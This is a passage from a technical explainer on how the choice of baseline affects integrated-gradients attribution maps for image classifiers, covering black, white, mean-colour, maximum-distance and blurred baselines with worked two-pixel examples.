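# Choosing a baseline for integrated gradients on images, and averaging over many with expected gradients

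## What integrated gradients computes and why it needs a baseline

Integrated gradients (IG) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a neural network. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed it at Google in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* as a tool for debugging models and showing users what a prediction is based on. For an image classifier, IG assigns each pixel a number, called its attribution, that represents the pixel's share of the model's output. The attribution map shows these numbers as an image.

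Integrated gradients (IG) needs a second image, called the baseline, to compare with the input. It divides the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline among the input's pixels. The mathematics doesn't determine the baseline, so the user has to choose one, and a different choice can completely change the attribution map. Newer methods that build on IG also require a baseline. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) starts from the IG formula to score whole paths through a network, and its worked example uses a baseline of zeros.

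### Outputs, gradients and flat regions

To a classifier, a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. A network for ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs behind most experiments on IG, turns that list into 1,000 raw scores, one per class. These are the logits, $z_1$ to $z_{1000}$, and they can take any positive or negative value. A last step, the softmax, converts them into probabilities that are positive and sum to 1:

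$$y_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

The class with the highest logit also has the highest probability, so logits and probabilities give the same predicted label, but they can give different attribution maps. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, point out that adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, but it does change the logits' gradients if that amount varies with the pixels. Two networks with identical probabilities can therefore have different logit maps. Lerma and Lucas favour probabilities for IG. Other researchers explain logits, because the softmax squashes large scores together. In what follows, $f$ is whichever score the user chooses to explain.

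The gradient of $f$ at an image gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which $f$ changes as that value alone increases. In a linear model, the gradient is the list of coefficients, which people have long treated as measures of importance, so it was a natural first candidate for explaining deep networks too.

A network's gradients at an image often fail to show which pixels it relied on. In an earlier preprint, *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) examined a photograph that the GoogleNet network labelled "reflex camera" with probability 0.994. Most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. To test whether the network was using those regions, they blacked them out and ran it again. The probability rose slightly, to 0.997, and the large gradients still fell mostly outside the camera.

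When a feature matters but its gradient is zero, the usual cause is saturation, which means the output has already flattened out at the input. The 2017 paper has a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. This function rises in a straight line from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays at 1. Take the baseline to be 0 and the input to be 2. The output goes from 0 to 1, and since only $x$ changed, the whole increase should be attributed to $x$. But the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, because it measures only the effect of a tiny change at that point and not how the output got to 1.

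The outputs of real networks also flatten. Sundararajan and colleagues dimmed thirty random ImageNet photographs by multiplying every pixel by a factor between 0 and 1, and plotted GoogleNet's output against the factor. Every curve flattened, most of them by the time the factor reached about 0.2. The logits flattened as well, so the softmax was not the cause.

### Adding up gradients along a line

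IG collects gradients all the way from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. The image a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the straight line between them is $x' + \alpha(x - x')$. If the baseline is black, this is the photograph at a fraction $\alpha$ of its brightness. Let $s_i(\alpha)$ be the slope of $f$ with respect to pixel value $i$ at that intermediate image, which is the partial derivative $\partial f / \partial x_i$ there. The attribution of pixel value $i$ is

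$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \times \int_0^1 s_i(\alpha)\, d\alpha$$

The integral averages the slope over the whole line, as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. The attribution is this average slope multiplied by the factor in front, which is the change in the pixel value from baseline to input.

In the one-variable example, the distance is 2, and the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average slope is therefore ½, and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the change in the function's output.

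The attributions always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. This holds because, by the chain rule, summing distance times slope over all pixel values gives the rate at which $f$ changes as $\alpha$ grows, and integrating that rate gives the total change in $f$.

Deep networks have no closed formula for the integral, so in practice a program adds up gradients at $m$ evenly spaced points:

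$$IG_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i) \times \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\left(x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}$$

With five steps, the one-variable example has points at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slope is 1 at two of them, so the estimate is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. With 25 steps it is 0.96. Both estimates are below 1, the total that completeness requires. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and they advise developers to check the total and use more steps if the error is too large.

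The lower end of that range looks optimistic. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, measured the gap for Inception V3 on about 40,000 correctly classified ImageNet images. The gap was 71% of the true difference in output at 16 steps, 37% at 32, 17% at 64 and 6.6% at 128.

Passing the check also doesn't guarantee that each pixel's attribution is accurate, because one that is too high can offset one that is too low. As Swain and Singhi note, the gap in the total is therefore only a lower bound on the combined error of the pixels. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) similarly proves that the completeness error equals the numerical error of the integral for the total, so that error doesn't measure the accuracy of individual pixels. A more direct test is to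 compare whole maps made with different numbers of steps. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of weather models, correlates the attributions at $m$ steps with those at $2m$. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) compares maps of the AlexNet network with maps made at 300 steps and concludes that 128 steps are enough. Such a test should come before any comparison of baselines, because two poorly converged maps can differ for reasons unrelated to the baselines.

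IG addresses saturation by including the part of the line where the output climbs, so it gives credit that the plain gradient misses. But much of an IG map may still come from the part where the output barely changes, and using more steps does not fix this. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, split the line at the point where the logit has completed 90% of its rise. For Inception V3 with a baseline of zeros, that point came on average 28% of the way along. They then computed a separate map from each part. By completeness, the flat part's attributions sum to only 10% of the total change, but they were large positive and negative numbers that largely cancelled, and their total absolute size was about 2.5 times that of the climb's attributions. The full map was more similar to the flat part's map (cosine similarity 0.88) than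 to the climb's (0.63).

### A model with two pixels

A toy case makes the role of the baseline visible without any of this numerical trouble. Let an image have two pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white, and let the model be

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_2 - x_1$$

The input is $(0, 1)$, a dark object pixel beside a bright background pixel. The model crudely detects dark objects on light backgrounds. Its output for this input is 1, and it would fall if the object got lighter or the background darker.

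Take the black image $(0, 0)$ as the baseline. The slopes are the same everywhere, −1 for the first pixel and +1 for the second, so the integral needs no approximation:

$$IG_1 = (0 - 0) \times (-1) = 0, \qquad IG_2 = (1 - 0) \times 1 = 1$$

The attributions sum to 1, which equals $f(0,1) - f(0,0) = 1 - 0$, so completeness holds exactly. The background pixel gets all of the attribution and the object pixel gets none, even though the model responds equally strongly to both. The object pixel has the same value as the baseline, so its slope is multiplied by a distance of zero. This effect is known as baseline-colour blindness.

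### Why there has to be a baseline

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" (2017) argues that attribution needs a baseline because of how people assign blame. When we call something the cause of an outcome, we compare what happened with what would have happened in its absence. Without a baseline to compare against, the statement "this pixel contributed 0.3" has no meaning.

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, make the same point with the example of a car's speed, which is meaningful only relative to something at rest. People don't mention the road because everyone assumes the speed is relative to it. Cui and Fan complain that most explanation methods also leave out the baseline, even though there is no shared assumption to make the omission harmless.

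For images, it is hard to define what it means for a pixel to be absent. IG derives from the Aumann–Shapley value, a method in cooperative game theory that economists use to split the cost of a joint project among its participants. Absence is well defined there, because a participant is either in the coalition or out of it, and one who demands nothing adds nothing to the cost. An image classifier, however, needs a number for every pixel, so the user has to represent a missing pixel with an actual colour, which may itself affect the model's output. Deciding what counts as an absent pixel is called the problem of missingness, and each choice of baseline is one answer to it.

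*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), an article in the online journal Distill, uses a medical example to show how misleading a default baseline can be. Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk from several measurements, including blood sugar. A baseline of all zeros sets blood sugar to 0, which doesn't represent missing information because a reading of 0 would be fatal. If a patient did have that reading, integrated gradients would give it an attribution of zero because the input equals the baseline.

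Cui and Fan nonetheless favour zeros for images. They argue that pixel values count up from 0, so a fully black image is the implicit reference whenever anyone describes a picture. They concede that black is not neutral for the model. DETR, an object detection network, still outputs boxes and class scores for a black image, and they propose measuring change from those outputs. That is a consistent way to read the attributions, but the argument from the number 0 is weak because it depends on an encoding convention. If the scale were reversed so that 0 stood for white, and the model were retrained, the same reasoning would lead to a white baseline for the same photographs. The car analogy shows that some reference is necessary but doesn't help in choosing one.

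### What the axioms leave open

IG's reputation rests largely on a set of axioms, properties that any reasonable attribution method ought to have. One might hope they would settle the baseline too. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, set out six of them formally:

- Sensitivity(a): if input and baseline differ in one pixel value only, and the outputs differ, that value gets a non-zero attribution.
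- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, however different their insides.
- Completeness: the attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$.
- Linearity: the attributions for $a f + b g$ are $a$ times those for $f$ plus $b$ times those for $g$.
- Sensitivity(b), or dummy: a pixel value on which the function does not depend gets zero.
- Symmetry: if swapping two pixel values never changes the output, and the two are equal in the input and equal in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

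IG satisfies all six axioms for every baseline, so they give no reason to prefer a black image over noise or an unrelated photograph. The proof of completeness works between any two endpoints. The slope with respect to a pixel that doesn't affect the output is zero along every line, and the integral of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the integrals wherever the line starts. Only symmetry depends on the baseline's values, and it applies only when the baseline gives the two symmetric pixels the same value.

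The 2017 paper made the stronger claim that its axioms single out IG. It argued that only path methods, which add up gradients along a path from baseline to input, satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and that only the straight path also preserves symmetry. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the claim about path methods is false as stated. It relies on a theorem from cost sharing, which assumes that extra demand never lowers the total cost, but a classifier's output can fall as a pixel brightens. They repair the claim with an additional axiom. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reviews these criticisms and offers other sets of axioms. The dispute is about whether IG is the right method for a given baseline and doesn't affect which baseline to choose.

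### The advice in the 2017 paper

With the axioms silent, Sundararajan and colleagues fell back on practical guidance. They ask two things of a baseline.

The model's score on the baseline should be near zero. Completeness then gives $\sum_i IG_i \approx f(x)$, so the user can ignore the baseline and treat the attributions as parts of the prediction itself. A black image meets this condition for GoogleNet.

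The baseline should also convey a complete absence of signal. The paper adds this requirement because a near-zero score is easy to get from an image that still contains signal. An adversarial example is an image with tiny changes designed to mislead a network, and such changes can make a picture of a microscope score zero for "elephant". If that picture were the baseline, the attributions could contain artefacts of the altered microscope as well as evidence about the elephant.

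The baseline should also convey an absence of signal. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" treats black and random noise as equally good in this respect, since neither contains an object, but prefers black because it may give cleaner pictures of edges. It also notes that a black image is a valid input for the network and matches what people would intuitively call an absence of signal.

The first requirement, a near-zero score, rules out very little. A network with 1,000 classes assigns a near-zero probability for "elephant" to almost any ordinary photograph without an elephant in it, even if nobody has altered the photograph to fool the network. The requirement also makes sense only for probabilities. A logit of zero has no special meaning, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the prediction unchanged. (Later work has proposed several stricter definitions of a neutral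 output.) The choice of baseline therefore rests mostly on the second requirement, which nobody can measure. It depends on what a person sees in a black image, but the explanation is supposed to be about the model. In the two-pixel model, the black baseline scores exactly zero and a person sees no object in it, yet the dark object still gets an attribution of zero. The argument for preferring black to noise is even weaker, since a clean-looking map is not necessarily accurate.

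### Drawing the map

Displaying the attributions as an image involves several more choices. These are easy to overlook, and they can make the attributions from two baselines look more alike or more different than they are.

IG returns three numbers per pixel, one for each colour channel. The Distill article adds the three, takes the absolute value of the sum, and caps values at the 99th percentile, so that brighter means more important. Because it adds first, a pixel with +0.5 in red and −0.5 in blue comes out as 0. When Sundararajan and colleagues drew plain gradients in 2016, they took absolute values before adding, which would turn the same pair into 1.

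Taking the absolute value also discards the sign, so a pixel that counted against the class looks like one that counted for it. The sign can be informative, as when the 2017 paper showed positive attributions in green and negative ones in red for a network that grades diabetic eye disease. Small lesions in the retina came out red inside and green around the edge, which suggests that the network responds to their boundaries. The sign is harder to use on everyday photographs. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) found that absolute values gave clearer pictures of gradients on ImageNet, possibly because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one produce opposite signs for the same evidence.

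The cap limits the effect of a few pixels whose values are much larger than the rest. Smilkov and colleagues report that a map may come out almost entirely black without it. The cap also makes the top 1% of pixels, about 500 in a 224 by 224 image, appear at the same full brightness, however much their values differ. Each map has its own 99th percentile, so equal brightness in two maps does not mean equal attribution.

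Multiplying an image by its attributions for display can hide differences between baselines. The 2017 paper used this method for ordinary photographs, so that important pixels kept their brightness and the rest went dark. A black pixel stays black whatever its attribution, so someone who switched to a baseline that credits the dark parts of an object would not see the change.

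## Black, white and other single-colour baselines

Black is the usual baseline for photographs, although, as *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) remarks, many researchers argue that it is not the best one. The main objection is baseline-colour blindness, which comes from the factor $x_i - x'_i$ in the IG formula. When a pixel value equals its baseline value, the attribution is

$$IG_i(x) = 0 \times \int_0^1 s_i(\alpha)\, d\alpha = 0$$

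where $s_i(\alpha)$ is the slope for that pixel value at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line.

A pixel that is black in both the photograph and the baseline gets an attribution of exactly zero, whatever the size of the integral, even if the classifier depends on that pixel more than on any other. The pixel stays black in every intermediate image, so IG never compares two images in which it differs. Using more steps doesn't help, because the zero isn't a numerical error.

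Pixels close to the baseline colour also get less attribution. With a black baseline and pixel values from 0 to 1, a value of 0.02 gets one-fiftieth of the attribution that a value of 1 would get with the same average slope. The effect applies to each colour channel separately. A pure red pixel has green and blue values of 0, so under a black baseline it can get attribution only through its red value, even if the model responds to the lack of green and blue.

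Smilkov and colleagues described the problem in 2017 for maps that multiply a gradient by the image. They noted that if 0 encodes black, the map for a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background will never highlight the ball.

### Killer whales and beetles

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows the effect on real photographs. It uses Inception V4, a network that labels over 80% of the ImageNet validation images correctly, and four photographs that the network classified correctly with high confidence. In the IG map for "killer whale", the black parts of the animal stay dark, and in the map for "goldfinch", the green background lights up. Readers can also choose a colour from a photograph as the baseline. Pixels of that colour go dark in the map, even where they belong to the main object.

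The map would have been dark over the killer whale's black skin whether or not Inception V4 relied on it, so the map isn't evidence either way. To find out, one would have to change the black regions and run the network again, or use a different baseline.

Other researchers have also found that integrated gradients with a black baseline can miss dark objects. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, show an example where the centre of a black beetle gets no attribution but bright background pixels do get some. Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, report that maps made with a zero baseline mostly fail to highlight dark objects. They also object that an all-black image is a statistical outlier for most pretrained models, so an explanation relative to it may be irrelevant. The same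 objection applies to a uniform image of any colour, since ordinary photographs are not uniform.

### The same two pixels against white and grey

In the two-pixel model, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_2 - x_1$ at the input $(0, 1)$, the black baseline gave the dark object pixel 0 and the bright background pixel 1. With a white baseline, $(1, 1)$, the attributions are

$$IG_1 = (0 - 1) \times (-1) = 1, \qquad IG_2 = (1 - 1) \times 1 = 0$$

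and with mid-grey, $(0.5, 0.5)$, they are

$$IG_1 = (0 - 0.5) \times (-1) = 0.5, \qquad IG_2 = (1 - 0.5) \times 1 = 0.5$$

A user might also compute the black and white maps separately and average them, which gives $(0 + 1)/2 = 0.5$ for each pixel.

| Baseline | Object pixel | Background pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 1 |
| White | 1 | 0 |
| Mid-grey | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average of the black and white maps | 0.5 | 0.5 |

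The model and the input are the same in every row, but a reader would conclude from the black map alone that the model relies on the background, and from the white map alone that it relies on the object.

More generally, with a uniform baseline of brightness $c$, the object gets an attribution of $c$ and the background gets $1 - c$, so the user can produce any split between the two pixels by choosing $c$. Completeness holds for every split, and every uniform baseline meets the 2017 paper's requirement of a near-zero score because the model's output on it is $c - c = 0$.

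The grey baseline's even split matches the equal weights the model gives the two pixels, but a grey baseline would give the object pixel zero if it were mid-grey instead of black. A white baseline likewise gives little or no attribution to snow, paper and polar bears. Picking a colour that doesn't occur in the photograph, such as a bright magenta, ensures that no pixel matches the baseline exactly. But attributions would still depend on how far each pixel is from magenta, and there is no reason to think that pixels far from magenta matter more. The colour would also have to change from one photograph to the next, which would make their attribution maps hard to compare.

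### Combining black and white

Kapishnikov and colleagues combine the black and white maps in XRAI, a method that adds up IG attributions over whole regions of an image. Their justification is that the distances to the two baselines always sum to the same amount:

$$|x_i - 0| + |x_i - 1| = 1 \quad \text{for every } x_i \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

They conclude that using black and white baselines together gives every pixel an equal chance of contributing, whatever its colour. In their tests, the combination did better than black alone. Unlike a random baseline, it gives the same map each time.

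The equation uses absolute distances, but IG uses signed ones. These are $x_i$ from black and $x_i - 1$ from white, and their average is $x_i - 0.5$, the signed distance from mid-grey. In a linear model the slope is the same along both lines, so averaging the black and white maps gives exactly the mid-grey map, and a mid-grey pixel still gets zero attribution.

A deep network's slopes differ between the two lines, so the cancellation is usually incomplete. If the average slope for a mid-grey pixel is $s_b$ on the line from black and $s_w$ on the line from white, its combined attribution is

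$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.5\, s_b - 0.5\, s_w\right) = \tfrac{1}{4}(s_b - s_w)$$

This measures how much the two slopes disagree. It can be close to zero for a pixel with a large slope on both lines. Taking absolute values before averaging prevents the cancellation, but then the attributions no longer sum to a difference in output, and XRAI relies on signed sums to find regions that count for or against a class. So the combination reliably helps with black and white objects, but the equation doesn't guarantee equal treatment for the colours in between. (Expected gradients takes averaging much further, with many baselines instead of two.)

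### The case for giving missing features zero

Defenders of IG can reply that this blindness is intended, because the baseline represents absence and an absent feature should get no credit. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* acknowledges that this idea is central to what a baseline is and that the inventors of IG knew about the effect. Smilkov and colleagues give a related reason for multiplying by the input. In a linear model $y = Wx$, the product $w_i x_i$ is the amount feature $i$ adds to the score. The black object pixel in the two-pixel model adds $-1 \times 0 = 0$, so an attribution of zero is correct in that sense.

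The defence works if the baseline value means that nothing is there. This is nearly true of MNIST, a standard dataset of small images of handwritten digits, because the digits are white strokes on black and a black pixel has no ink. But a missing stroke can still be evidence. A 3 differs from an 8 mainly because its left side is open, and a black baseline gives those empty pixels zero attribution however strongly they affect the network's output.

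The defence fails for a photograph of a black beetle, because the black pixels are the beetle. The same confusion occurs in the blood-sugar example, where a real reading of 0 equals the number chosen to mean "missing". In both cases the input has the same value as the baseline even though nothing is absent.

A black baseline is a particular problem in medical images, where the dark region may be the disease. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-18 networks to distinguish melanoma from two other kinds of skin lesion. They used random noise as the baseline instead of black, because black is strongly associated with melanoma and $x - x'$ would therefore approach zero on the lesion. They based this argument on the formula rather than on a measured comparison with black. It is also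 slightly too simple, because a dark brown lesion is not fully black and would keep some attribution.

What it keeps may have an unexpected sign. Suppose the object pixel in the two-pixel model is a very dark grey, 0.2, so that the input is $(0.2, 1)$ and the output is 0.8. The black baseline then gives

$$IG_1 = (0.2 - 0) \times (-1) = -0.2, \qquad IG_2 = (1 - 0) \times 1 = 1$$

The dark pixel now appears to count against the prediction, even though the model detects dark objects. The negative attribution is correct relative to black, since a pixel of 0.2 is lighter than black and so lowers the score. Relative to white, the same pixel gets $(0.2 - 1) \times (-1) = +0.8$.

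The same thing may have happened in the retinal photographs that Sundararajan and colleagues explained with a black baseline. The attributions were negative inside the lesions and positive around the edges, which they took as a sign that the network focuses on boundaries. But no pixel is darker than black, so the distance is never negative, and a negative attribution means that the average slope is negative, so brightening those pixels lowers the disease score. Some lesions caused by diabetes, such as small bleeds, are darker than the retina around them. If the lesions in the photograph were dark too, the negative attributions could mean that the network treats their darkness as a sign of disease. With a baseline in the colour of healthy retina, the distance would be negative, and the attributions inside the lesions would become positive if the slopes stayed negative.

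Both readings fit the published map. A second map with a lighter baseline could help decide between them, but Sundararajan and colleagues used only black for this network. The question matters beyond this figure because, as Margeloiu and colleagues mention, black is a common baseline for diabetic eye disease.

### What a baseline of zeros looks like

Papers and programs often describe the baseline as "zero" or "all zeros" and assume that this means black. Whether it does depends on preprocessing, the rescaling of pixel values before they enter the network. Many ImageNet networks standardise each colour channel by subtracting its mean over the training images and dividing by its standard deviation. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the usual means are 0.485 for red, 0.456 for green and 0.406 for blue, and the usual standard deviations are 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. A red value $v$ enters the network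 as

$$\frac{v - 0.485}{0.229}$$

which is zero when $v = 0.485$. Doing the same for the other channels and converting to the familiar scale of 0 to 255 gives a colour of about RGB (124, 116, 104), a slightly brownish grey. Black enters the network as about (−2.12, −2.04, −1.80). Other networks rescale pixels to run from −1 to 1, and then zero is mid-grey.

Someone who passes an array of zeros to a standardising network therefore gets a mean-colour baseline, probably without realising it. The blind spot moves from black objects to brownish-grey ones, such as stone, fur or bare wood. Black pixels, which the user expects to be missing from the map, are among those furthest from the baseline. If the map is dark over a black object, the user might blame baseline-colour blindness when the cause is that the average slopes there are small.

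The safe procedure is to create the baseline as an ordinary picture and preprocess it in the same way as the photograph. Published descriptions of baselines can be ambiguous. Goh and colleagues, for example, call theirs "zero (black image)" but also refer to the inputs after normalisation, so zero could mean either black or the mean colour. Dark objects are missing from their maps, which suggests black, since a mean-colour baseline would have hidden mid-toned objects instead.

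A user might also choose the mean colour on purpose, as the value to assume for a pixel when nothing is known about it. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) discusses the same choice for tabular data, using Shapley values, which divide a prediction among features by switching them from baseline to input one at a time. It warns that an all-zeros baseline can give counterintuitive results because the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. With a mean baseline, a person of average height and weight gets zero attribution for both features. That seems reasonable for height, where being average is unremarkable, but less so for a pixel, because an object of exactly the mean colour may still be what the network recognised.

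### Shifting the data under a fixed baseline

The ambiguity of zero is also behind a well-known criticism of IG. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) proposed a requirement called input invariance: if a change to the data doesn't affect the model's predictions, it shouldn't affect the explanation. They tested for it with two networks built to make identical predictions.

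They trained the first network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. To make the second, they added a constant $m = -1$ to every pixel, so that values ran from −1 to 0, and changed only the biases in the first layer to compensate. A neuron in that layer with weights $w$ and bias $b$ gets the new bias $b - w^T m$, and its value is unchanged:

$$w^T(x + m) + b - w^T m = w^T x + b$$

Everything after the first layer is therefore the same too. The two networks give the same output for every digit, have the same 98.3% accuracy, and have the same gradients at corresponding images. But with a baseline of zeros, IG produces different maps for the two networks.

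The two-pixel model shows why. Subtracting 1 from both pixels turns the input $(0, 1)$ into $(-1, 0)$. The formula $f = x_2 - x_1$ doesn't need to change, because the two shifts cancel. With a baseline of $(0, 0)$, the attributions are now

$$IG_1 = (-1 - 0) \times (-1) = 1, \qquad IG_2 = (0 - 0) \times 1 = 0$$

These are the attributions a white baseline gave before the shift, because 0 is white in the new encoding. Likewise, Kindermans and colleagues were comparing the first network's digits with a black image and the second network's with a white one. When they set the baseline to the dataset's lowest pixel value, which is black in both encodings, the maps were identical.

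They then found shifts for which this definition also fails. Instead of a constant, they added a checkerboard image to every digit and again adjusted the biases to keep the predictions the same. The checkerboard appeared in the IG maps with both the zero baseline and the black one. They also calculated a shift that would make the gradient times the input look like a hand-drawn cat, limiting the shift to ±0.3 so that the digit remained visible. The cat then appeared in the IG maps for the digits.

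### What the shifts prove

These experiments show that a number does not adequately define a baseline, because a rule such as "use zeros" or "use the lowest pixel value" can produce a different picture when the encoding changes. In the checkerboard encoding, an image of uniform numbers corresponds to an ordinary image with a checkerboard subtracted from it, so it is unsurprising that using it as the baseline leaves a checkerboard in the map.

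They don't show that IG gives inconsistent answers to the same comparison. If the user adds $m$ to the baseline as well as to the input, the distance is unchanged:

$$(x + m) - (x' + m) = x - x'$$

The gradients along the line are the same too, so the maps agree exactly, including for the checkerboard and the cat. In the shifted two-pixel model, black is $(-1, -1)$, and using it as the baseline restores the original attributions of 0 and 1.

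In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) call this property Affine Scale Invariance and include it among their axioms. In their example, a model takes temperature as an input, and the attribution should be the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* states that, for a conversion $T$ that rescales and shifts a feature, the attributions for $(x, x', F)$ must equal those for $(T(x), T(x'), F \circ T^{-1})$. The baseline therefore has to be converted along with the input and the model. If a user converts the temperature to Fahrenheit but leaves the baseline at 0, the baseline changes from the freezing point of water to about −18 °C. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) had already proved that the Aumann–Shapley method has the property.

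Kindermans and colleagues partly anticipated this answer. They note that many methods would pass if normalising the data first undid the shift, but they object that this fixes one case at a time and wouldn't be enough for some other transformations. They have a point, because the invariance covers only shifts and rescalings. Image files usually store brightness on a nonlinear scale, and converting them to physical light intensity turns the straight line between two pictures into a curve. IG maps computed before and after that conversion can differ even if both endpoints show the same pictures.

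The criticism also still matters to anyone who receives a model without full details of its preprocessing, because they can't tell which image a tensor of zeros represents. Someone who wanted to mislead them could hide a pattern in the encoding.

Even when the preprocessing is fully documented, Affine Scale Invariance only helps the user convert a baseline from one encoding to another, not choose which image to use as the baseline. In the two-pixel model, black and white both convert exactly between the two encodings, but they still give opposite maps.

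## Maximum-distance, blurred and noise baselines

Integrated gradients with a uniform baseline gives no attribution to pixels of the baseline's colour, so an obvious remedy is a baseline that varies from pixel to pixel. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* tries four: the image farthest from the input, a blurred copy of the input, uniform random noise, and the input with Gaussian noise added. None has replaced the black image, which Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) still use for the path methods they compare in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* and call standard practice. But the choice does affect the results. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) cites an ImageNet study in which black, Gaussian noise and maximum-distance baselines led to different attributions.

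### The farthest possible image

The maximum-distance baseline is the valid image with the largest total absolute difference from the input. To build it, a program moves every pixel value to the farther end of its range. On a scale from 0 to 1, values below 0.5 become 1 and values above 0.5 become 0. The distance in the IG formula then has size

$$|x_i - x'_i| = \max(x_i,\ 1 - x_i) \geq 0.5$$

so no pixel disappears from the map because of its colour. Black and white pixels still have an advantage over mid-grey ones, but it is at most a factor of two. With a black baseline there is no limit to the advantage of a white pixel over a nearly black one.

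In the two-pixel model, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_2 - x_1$ at the input $(0, 1)$, the farthest image is $(1, 0)$:

$$IG_1 = (0 - 1) \times (-1) = 1, \qquad IG_2 = (1 - 0) \times 1 = 1$$

Both pixels now get equal credit. The attributions sum to 2, although the model's output on the input is only 1. Completeness still holds, because the output on the baseline is $0 - 1 = -1$. The attributions therefore account for the rise from −1 to 1 between a dark object on a bright background and a bright object on a dark one, a comparison in which neither pixel is absent.

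For a photograph, the maximum-distance baseline is a crude negative. Each colour channel is either fully on or fully off, so only eight colours are possible, but the outlines of large objects often survive. The Distill article's main objection is that this baseline contains a lot of information about the original image, so the map no longer explains the prediction relative to a lack of information. The problem is worst for MNIST digits, whose pixels are mostly close to black or white. The farthest image from a white 3 on black is a readable black 3 on white.

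For at least the first half of the line, the network also receives fading negatives of the photograph. A dark value $a$ and a light value $b$ in the photograph have baseline values of 1 and 0, so the interpolated value for $a$ stays above the one for $b$ until $\alpha$ reaches $1/(1 + b - a)$, which is never less than ½.

The switch at 0.5 can also create false edges. Two neighbouring pixels in an evenly shaded sky might have values of 0.49 and 0.51. The first gets a baseline of 1 and the second a baseline of 0, so their distances from baseline are −0.51 and +0.51. If the model has the same average slope for both, they get equal and opposite attributions, and a signed map shows a sharp boundary between them.

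### A blurred copy of the input

A blurred photograph is closer to what people mean by missing information. The idea comes from *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017). Fong and Vedaldi searched for the smallest region of an image whose deletion would make a classifier's score drop sharply. They considered deleting the region by filling it with an average colour, adding noise or blurring it, and they wanted the change to resemble one that could plausibly happen to a real photograph.

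They preferred blur because constant colours and noise more easily create sharp contrasts that trigger odd behaviour in the network. In one example with a constant colour, the search should have deleted a pole but instead added sharp, unnatural shapes to the sky, and the network no longer recognised the image.

This supports a blurred IG baseline only indirectly. The shapes in the sky appeared because an optimiser was searching for any change that would lower the score, and because replacing part of a picture creates edges around that part. An IG baseline covers the whole image and isn't found by an optimiser, and a uniform baseline has no contrasts.

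The blurred baseline is the input image with each pixel value replaced by a weighted average of the values around it. The weights follow a bell-shaped Gaussian curve whose width, $\sigma$, is measured in pixels. Blurring assumes that neighbouring features are related, which is true of pixels but not always of the columns in a table, as *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021) points out.

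A row of six pixels shows the effect on the map. The first three pixels are black (0) and the last three are white (1). The blur averages each pixel with its two neighbours, repeating the end values beyond the borders. The third pixel becomes $(0 + 0 + 1)/3 = 1/3$ and the fourth becomes $(0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2/3$. The others don't change.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
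| Input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three-pixel blur | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Input minus three-pixel blur | 0 | 0 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Input minus five-pixel blur | 0 | −1/5 | −2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 0 |

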